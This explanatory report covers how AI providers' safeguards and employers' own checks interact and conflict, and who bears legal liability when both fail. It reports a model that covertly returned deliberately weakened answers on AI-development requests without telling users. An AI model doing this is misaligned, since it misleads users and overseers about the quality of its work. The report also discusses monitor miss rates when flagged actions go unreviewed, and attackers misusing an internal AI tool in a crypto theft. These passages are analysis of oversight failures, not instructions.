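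Providers may also ask to monitor customers more closely when they relax their filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the program's earlier application form, excluded customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The program still requires data storage by default, but customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can now take part without it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI also warned that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on ZDR, particularly for customers using other companies' platforms. Providers have good reason to want better monitoring when they filter less, but customers with the strictest confidentiality duties may find it hardest to accept.

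OpenAI has a comparable program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers only a specified person or service, project, model and product. Approval doesn't define what the customer's agent may attack, so OpenAI tells customers to check each sensitive action against the approved scope of the test and block it if nobody is available to review it. The employer therefore has more to check after approval than before.

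#### Biology and law

Biologists had similar trouble when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Silicon Canals reported that the model's biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to an older model. According to Forrester, some approved biology researchers could use Mythos 5, the same model with certain safeguards removed. A hospital without that access had to accept the older, weaker model's answer, complain or use another company's model.

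There appears to be no published case of a classifier blocking a law firm's authorized work, but it could easily happen. A lawyer defending someone accused of hacking might ask a model to explain malicious code in the evidence, and the request could look like preparation for an attack. The cyber programs may not help, because a law firm's main business isn't security.

### The provider answers with a weaker model

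A provider can pass a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If the provider tells the user, the disagreement is at least visible. Fable 5 worked this way from the start for questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

Anthropic hid the restriction for one other subject, advanced AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests on this subject, such as building the systems used to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the practice in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document.

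Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologized the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic added that a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests on this subject to Claude Opus 4.8 and give developers using its API a reason for each refusal.

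Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since an attacker can learn something about the filter from each visible block. But an employer can work around a refusal more easily than a bad answer that looks normal. If the bank's developers were building their own AI system and got such an answer, they could spend weeks looking for an error in their own work.

OpenAI also reroutes suspicious requests. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed flagged cyber requests to the older GPT-5.2. The user saw a notice, and the logs recorded which model answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from that account. Earlier, in February, a user posted a log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that showed the older model answering, and complained of getting no notice. We can't tell from one user's log how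 common rerouting without notice was.

Substituting one model for another can also spoil tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organizations trying to evaluate Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model. Yang had a related problem in the study of combined checks, where an older version of Claude Opus answered 50 of 112 batches of questions meant for a newer one. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the response field naming the model.

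The provider decides which model answers. The bank can still protect itself by recording the model named in each response and by setting its memo tool to reject answers from any model the bank has not tested. These checks would not have revealed the hidden limits on Fable 5, because the same model gave the weaker answer.

### The employer blocks what the provider allows

In June 2026, Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day data storage rule, a safeguard against misuse. Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft told staff to use its own products instead.

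The employer makes the final decision about what is allowed on its own accounts, devices and network. It doesn't have to justify a block to the provider, and an employee who disagrees can usually appeal only inside the company. Appeals need to be quick because some blocks are mistakes, about 1,000 of them at the bank in the invented example. An analyst who has to wait two days for permission to send a harmless memo may turn to a personal account, where only the provider's check applies.

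### The provider raises a flag and the employer dismisses it

An employer that dismisses a flag has often looked into it and found nothing wrong. In the invented example, the provider's check raises 18 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Only 15% are correct, so a bank could dismiss five out of six flags and be right every time.

The provider's flag is much more likely to be correct if the bank's check has flagged the same request. Both checks flag 14.4 harmful requests and about one harmless one, so about 94% of their shared flags are correct, assuming their errors are independent. The bank could therefore help the provider a great deal by reporting whether its check also flagged a request, without sharing the prompt.

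Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers review the flags, so they decide first. But Anthropic's terms for customers using zero data retention with Fable models still let the company enforce its usage policy and withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. OpenAI can act on an alert alone, and the customer can then appeal.

#### What the provider can do without the content

The provider can ask the customer to explain the flagged activity or share evidence. It can also look for similar alerts at other customers, because the same pattern at five unrelated companies is harder to dismiss as an authorized test. If the provider is still worried, it can limit one user or one model while the customer investigates, before it considers closing the whole account.

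The prompts may not show the provider whether a manager approved a test. A signed test plan with dates and target systems would help more, and the bank could send one without revealing any client data.

The answer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the alert is about possible biological weapons development, the provider should probably restrict the user first and investigate afterwards, even though most such alerts may be false. If it is about an unusual login time, letting the bank investigate first makes sense. There appears to be no published case yet in which an employer dismissed a flag from either company's new system and the flag later proved correct.

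#### When the provider must tell the authorities

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so an employer cannot prevent a report by dismissing a flag. Because of this requirement, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026.

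The duty is much narrower for other crimes. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Anthropic considers only certain features of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act, so the duty may not apply to a request from the bank's memo tool. US law seems to impose no general duty on a model provider to report a customer it suspects of planning a cyberattack.

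Providers may still choose to report cases to law enforcement. OpenAI said in an April 2026 statement on violence that reviewers examine flagged activity in context and that it refers cases to the police when it considers this appropriate. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI's policy covered threats to other people and excluded self-harm.

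These referrals depend on someone being able to read the conversation. If OpenAI receives only an alert reading "cyber, high severity" from a bank's account, it can give the police little beyond the customer's name and the time of the alert. Investigators would have to get the prompts from the bank, which may itself be under suspicion.

### The provider suspends the whole company

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Belo's chief technology officer, quoted by NDTV, complained that an email had mentioned a violation of Anthropic's terms without any specifics. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and to connections with other software. The company had to appeal through a Google Form.

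Anthropic later restored the accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents also describes the suspension as a mistake. The published reports do not show whether one employee's activity caused the suspension.

One user's behavior can affect everyone else in a company. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. If 500 analysts use the bank's memo tool through one account, one analyst's violating requests count toward a warning for all of them.

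For its most capable cyber models, OpenAI gives developers a way to limit how many users a suspension affects. If the bank attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may temporarily suspend the whole organization. The identifier can be a code instead of the analyst's name, so the bank could keep the memo tool running for everyone else with little loss of privacy.

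#### How appeals work

The provider's decision to suspend a customer stands, at least in the short term, because the customer can't continue without the provider's servers. A company that Anthropic has suspended can now click "Request a review" on the restricted account screen. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal.

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may notify customers of the details and reasons when it takes action, and will reverse the action if their appeal succeeds. A later version of the page adds an appeals form and extra routes for people in the UK, Australia and Brazil. Neither company appears to offer business customers an appeal to an independent body.

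Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage measures how often Anthropic makes mistakes, because some people with a good case never appeal. The figures also don't separate a company like Belo from someone who opened a free account in an unsupported country.

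The speed of an appeal may matter more to a company than the odds of winning it. In its cyber rules, OpenAI mentions a seven-day limit on access and advises customers to contact support if they need access restored sooner. A bank that uses a model to answer fraud alerts may not be able to wait even a day, so it needs copies of important work outside the suspended account and a second provider it has already tested.

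### Does a second check make each side relax?

The bank and the provider are each tempted to leave these checks to the other, too. If both do, the two checks together can become worse than one good check.

Suppose the provider's check in the invented example catches 70% of harmful requests instead of 90%, and the bank's catches 40% instead of 80%. If either check can block a request on its own, 3.6 of the 20 harmful requests now pass (20 × 0.3 × 0.6). The provider's check alone, at its original 90%, would have let through 2.

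No published study appears to have tested whether employers check less because a provider also checks, or whether providers check less because an employer does. The closest evidence is from Yang, on software that passes difficult decisions to a person. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every request it sent for human review counted as caught, but 9.8% if nobody reviewed those requests. Similarly, a provider that sends flags to a bank could have excellent detection figures even if the bank leaves the flags unread.

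The bank could check whether someone reviews flagged requests by sending test cases through the whole process, since testing the software alone would not show this. It might agree with the provider on ten harmless requests that should raise a flag, then measure how many reach a person and how long that person takes to respond.

### Which rule should settle a conflict?

The provider and the employer could agree on one of three rules:

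| Dispute | The stricter check prevails | The provider sets a floor | The better-informed party decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks an approved security test | The test stays blocked | The test can go ahead unless it is on the list of prohibited uses | The bank decides, because it knows what it approved |
| The bank blocks a model that the provider allows | The block stands | The block stands, because the bank may be stricter | The bank decides |
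| The bank dismisses a flag about a stolen account | The provider can restrict the account | The provider can act only if the flag concerns a prohibited use | It depends on whether the bank knows the user or the provider has seen the same thief elsewhere |
| One user sets off repeated alerts | The provider can stop everyone | The provider stops the prohibited activity | The bank identifies the user, and the provider limits only that user |

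Today's arrangement is closest to the first rule. That rule suits irreversible actions, such as a large payment or the release of client records. But it gives each side control over work that only the other understands, and it produces the most false alarms. In the example, about nine in ten false alarms come from the bank's scanner, so the bank could prevent many of them without asking the provider to change anything.

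A provider's floor protects people outside the contract, because a customer that wants to attack a competitor cannot turn it off. Anthropic already applies this idea when it separates prohibited cyber work from dual-use work. The main objection is that the provider sets the floor itself. Forrester points out that Anthropic decides how wide and how sensitive its safeguards are without any real public governance. For example, Goldman reports that critics of the hidden limits on AI research accused Anthropic of holding back competitors in the name of safety. A floor is easier to defend if it covers only severe harms, the provider publishes what it covers, and users can see when it applies.

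Letting the better-informed party decide would probably work best in ordinary cases. But the two sides may disagree about who knows more, and a dishonest customer can claim to know that everything is fine. The rule works better if they settle some details in advance. The bank could register its security testers and the systems they may test, and the provider could agree to contact a named person at the bank before it suspends more than one user.

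A sensible contract could combine these rules by letting the provider keep control over a short list of severe harms, the bank decide the rest after verification, and either side stop an irreversible action. It would also need to specify what happens while a disagreement is unresolved. The bank can wait for a decision on an ordinary credit memo, but not during a cyberattack. A verification process that takes seven business days won't help if the bank applies only after the attack has started.

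## Who is legally liable when both sets of checks fail?

When a harmful request passes both the bank's scanner and the provider's classifiers, no single law determines who bears the loss. The answer depends largely on who was harmed, because a client, a stranger and the bank itself have different claims against different companies. The contract between the bank and its provider divides the loss between them through indemnities and liability caps, but it doesn't bind a client or a stranger who never signed it.

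### A client whose data leaks

#### Compensation in Europe

If the client file reaches someone who should not have it, Article 82 of the GDPR lets the client claim compensation for financial loss and distress. The client can sue the bank, which is the controller. The client can also sue a processor, such as the model provider behind an enterprise account, but only if it broke one of the GDPR's rules for processors or went against the bank's lawful instructions. Either company avoids liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

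When the provider and the bank are both liable, the client can collect the full amount from either, and whichever pays can then recover the other's share. If a court set the damage at €5,000 and held the provider 40% responsible, the bank might pay the client €5,000 and ask the provider for €2,000. A liability cap could reduce the provider's payment to the bank, but not the client's claim.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on several defenses the bank might try. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), it required proof of actual damage but rejected any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, it held that fear of misuse can count as damage and that the controller must prove its security was adequate. In *juris* (2024), it held that a controller can't escape liability just by showing that an employee ignored instructions. A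 written ban on pasting client files into personal accounts would therefore not be enough to protect the bank.

Individual awards tend to be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the loss of control over data scraped from Facebook as damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be adequate compensation. At that rate, compensating 10,000 clients for a leak would cost the bank €1 million.

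#### Compensation in the United States

American clients have no general federal right to compensation for a leak, so they usually sue for negligence, for breach of contract or under state law. To prove negligence, the client has to show that the bank owed a duty of care, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognizes. Many claims fail on the last point. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required people who sue in federal court to show concrete harm, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

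California's privacy act gives victims of some breaches a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750 per person and now slightly more, if the company lacked reasonable security. The act's exemption for bank data does not extend to this right. An analyst's upload to a chatbot may or may not count as an unauthorized disclosure under the act.

US, Canadian and English law also hold employers liable for many wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An analyst who pastes a client file into ChatGPT to finish a credit memo is doing the bank's work, even though the bank forbids doing it that way. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge.

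#### A contractor's upload in New South Wales

In October 2025 the government of New South Wales, Australia, announced that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT that March. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a housing program for flood-hit areas, and the government estimated that the leak could affect up to 3,000 people.

The agency had not authorized the tool, but nothing stopped the upload. OpenAI's safeguards are designed to detect dangerous misuse, so there was little for them to flag. The agency had a better chance than OpenAI of noticing the upload, if it was checking what left its own systems. The public learned of the leak almost seven months later.

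The agency had to trace and notify the people affected. There appears to be no report that OpenAI or the contractor paid anything. The government said it had no evidence that the data had become public, which is reassuring for the applicants but makes it harder for them to prove a loss.

#### The Copilot fault

In early 2026, Microsoft's software failed to apply data loss prevention rules that some customers had written correctly to keep Copilot away from emails and documents labeled confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot Chat use labeled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on January 21, Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, and a week later it was still rolling out the fix. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill,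 2026) notes that Microsoft confirmed the fault had occurred despite active controls.

The customer's check and the supplier's check failed together because the customer relied on Microsoft to enforce the customer's rule. Microsoft was best placed to find the error, and Office365ITPros points out that checking a message in Sent Items looks like an easy test. Customers could have run that test too. The article's author labeled an email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it, but only after a reader had mentioned the problem and the fix had arrived. The author had not noticed that their own organization was affected.

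Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is plausible, because those folders normally hold a user's own messages. If Microsoft is right, a client named in one of the emails would struggle to show any damage.

The employer might still have a complaint, because a rule that excludes labeled emails looks like an instruction to a processor. In a notice quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, Microsoft said the emails were "being incorrectly processed". Microsoft could point to its documentation, which warned that labeled content remained available in Copilot Chat, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. But that warning is about labels, and these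 customers had also set up a rule to block Copilot.

There appear to be no reports of any payment to customers. When the fix went out, Microsoft had not explained whether the error had always existed or came with a later change, so customers couldn't tell how far back to look.

### A person harmed by an answer or a decision

The bank can also harm a client without leaking anything. If the memo tool invents a missed payment and the bank refuses the loan, the client will usually seek compensation from the bank first.

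The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, posted on another page of its website, did not allow the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued, in effect, to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle what a chatbot's supplier might owe an airline, because Moffatt sued only Air Canada.

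#### When the supplier answers directly

A supplier may be liable to the person harmed if its software takes over part of the deployer's job. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let Mobley, a job applicant, argue that Workday had acted as an agent of employers because they had allegedly handed it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

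By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software automatically rejects the bank's loan applicants faces more legal risk than one whose model drafts a memo for an analyst to check. However, the ruling interprets employment discrimination law, and another court might not extend it to lending.

#### The AI Act's duties

Breaching the main duties in the EU AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fine goes to the state, and the Act does not give a refused borrower compensation, but a breach may help the borrower prove that the bank was careless. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers based outside the EU. It therefore applies to Anthropic and OpenAI when they offer their models there.

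Companies that provide general-purpose models have to document them and give useful information to those who build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems have heavier duties. They have to manage risks, test accuracy and security, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers of these systems have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

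The list of high-risk uses includes evaluating an individual's creditworthiness, so it could cover the bank's memo tool. The exemption for narrow tasks might apply to a tool that only copies figures into a standard layout, but it doesn't apply to one that profiles a borrower.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
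- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. If managers told analysts to use their Claude accounts to grade loan applicants, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. The original provider would normally have to cooperate with the bank and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

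Retraining a model can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a bank would need for a memo tool.

#### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

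| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping staff understand AI | Providers and deployers | Since February 2025; softened in July 2026, so they must support AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level |
| Documentation and safety of general-purpose models | Model providers | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | Providers and deployers | From December 2, 2027 |
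| High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | From August 2, 2028 |

Systems already lawfully in use on the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. So a bank that launched its memo tool in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties for some time, but it would still have to follow data protection and lending law.

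### An outsider hurt by misuse

Suppose a thief uses the bank's stolen access key to get a model's help with an attack on a hospital, and neither the bank nor the provider notices the suspicious traffic. The attack corrupts medical records, and a patient gets the wrong treatment. The thief is liable but will probably never be found, so the patient and the hospital will try to hold the two companies liable for their failed checks.

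#### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software, so the old rules could govern the patient's claim if the model was released in November 2026.

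The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the attack ran through the bank's in-house tool, the bank could be that tool's manufacturer, and the model provider could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the thief instead used an enterprise account, the provider made the whole product.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements, the product's ability to keep learning and how it is likely to interact with other products. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed to do so. That could apply to prompt inspection software, but all such software misses something, and the directive does not specify how much it may miss.

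The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This would be difficult without access to the companies' records, so the directive helps in several ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
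3. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A component maker has another defense if the fault lies in the design of the larger product, so the model provider might blame the way the bank built its tool.

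If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them. Neither a hacker's involvement nor a contract reduces that amount. The company that paid can pursue the others under national law, but a small software company can have a larger manufacturer waive this right by contract. A bank that builds a start-up's software into its memo tool should check whether it has agreed to such a waiver.

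The directive protects only people, and only against death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. The hospital cannot use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. It also gives little protection to a client whose file leaks, because copying a file doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

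#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped the hospital bring a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital therefore depends on national law, which differs between member states.

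#### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. The patient's case would be stronger if the crime was foreseeable and the company had made it easier. For example, the bank might have ignored a warning that its key had been stolen, or the provider might have left dozens of serious flags unread.

If an employee carried out the attack, the bank's liability would depend partly on how closely the attack was connected with the employee's job. A security tester who strays from an approved target into the hospital's network may still be doing the bank's work, but an analyst who breaks into a former partner's medical records is not.

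People have also begun to sue AI companies over defective design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had used a companion chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims over the app's design go ahead, along with a claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. The case involved a consumer's death, and a company that lost only money would find it harder to make a similar claim.

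Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that others share the fault. If an agent working for the bank broke into a supplier's database on its own, neither the bank nor the provider could use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but each could still argue that the other was at fault.

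### Losses that stay with the employer

If the failure harms only the bank, the bank can't use most of these routes. The Product Liability Directive doesn't entitle companies to compensation, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for financial losses when the two sides have a contract. The bank must rely mainly on a claim under the contract, subject to its liability cap.

It usually can't recover much from the analyst either. German courts, for example, don't make employees pay for slight carelessness at work, and they split the loss between employer and employee for ordinary carelessness. They generally require full payment only for gross negligence or intent, and sometimes reduce it even for gross negligence.

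#### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describe the attack from the company's own report:

1. In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets.
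2. In September they offered another engineer a fake job interview and a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20 they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken more than 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then moved on to others.

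Several controls failed, and most had nothing to do with AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal thinks only the attackers' use of the victim's AI tool was new. A tighter permission on the signing service might have limited the theft even after the attackers took over the AI tool.

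Binance had the best chance of noticing, because it knew from June that someone was targeting its wallet team and then had nine days in October to spot the misuse of its tool. Segal adds that staff in the second engineer's position have a reason not to report the malware, because they would have to admit they were looking for another job. Segal has no information that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason, but recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish staff for such reports.

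The published accounts do not identify the model behind the internal tool. If an outside company ran the model, that company's classifiers may have processed some of the attackers' requests. If Binance ran the model itself, there may have been no provider-side monitoring.

Kommersant's *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026) reports that Binance fully reimbursed its users from its own reserves, the insurance fund of its futures business and part of an emergency fund, and bought the missing coins on the market.

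How much Binance will get back is unsettled. By November 3, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, around 45% of the total. On November 23, the US government asked a court to forfeit more than $1.1 billion in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins but cannot move them, so it would issue replacements to the government (Marquez, 2026, *Binance Hack*). A forfeiture order would not by itself return the money to Binance.

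Binance appears to have made no public claim against an AI supplier. Such a claim would be difficult because the supplier could argue that Binance controlled the credentials and permissions.

### Proving whose safeguard failed

To divide a loss between the bank and the provider, a court has to know what each check received and did. Often only one of the two companies has the records. If the analyst used a personal account, the provider has the chat, and the bank would need the analyst's help or a court order to get it. If the in-house memo tool runs under zero data retention (ZDR) and keeps no logs, neither company has the prompt.

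Missing records affect the two companies differently. In a GDPR claim, the bank has to prove that its security was adequate, so a lack of logs hurts the bank. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A provider that kept no records under a ZDR agreement has none to disclose, so the presumption against companies that withhold evidence may not apply. The claimant could instead argue that the missing records make proof excessively difficult. No court has ruled on this argument yet, because the new rules don't apply until next week.

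In the United States, companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If they lose electronic records after that, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can also tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone knew of a dispute would not normally lead to such an instruction.

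Many records are deleted before anyone discovers the problem. IBM's 2025 study found that identifying a breach took about six months on average, but Anthropic's default rule for its strongest models requires 30 days of storage. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs will help with high-risk systems from December 2027. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to retain data. It supervises the provider when the same company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. This power would not normally cover a memo tool that the bank built on another company's model.

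Even a full transcript may not show why the model answered as it did. Running the prompt again can produce a different answer, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. The bank should record the model version, its standing instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the permissions in force at the time. It should also keep its own scanner's result and any result the provider will share. A contract could require both companies to preserve their records within a day of an incident report, before automatic deletion removes them.

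### What insurers exclude and require

Cyber insurance usually covers the cost of responding to a breach and some lawsuits, general liability insurance covers injury and property damage, and professional liability insurance covers bad advice. An AI failure can fall under any of these policies or none of them.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. If the bank's policy contained the broadest of these, it might not cover the injured patient's claim. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

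Other insurers have added cover. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording confirming that its policies cover security failures involving AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla's policy could suit a bank worried about its AI system inventing loan figures, but someone first has to measure how well the system normally performs.

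An attack by a foreign state may also fall outside the policy. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A theft like the one at Binance would probably not reach that threshold, even if the FBI is right to blame North Korea, but some policies exclude more.

Insurers commonly ask about multi-factor login, backups and security software before they offer cover, and a wrong answer can lose a company that cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it protected its systems with multi-factor login but had used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

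The same could happen with AI controls. If a bank tells its insurer that it scans all AI prompts, but its scanner misses phones, voice conversations and AI features in other companies' software, the insurer may challenge the policy after a leak. The bank would be safer if it listed the accounts and devices it actually inspects.
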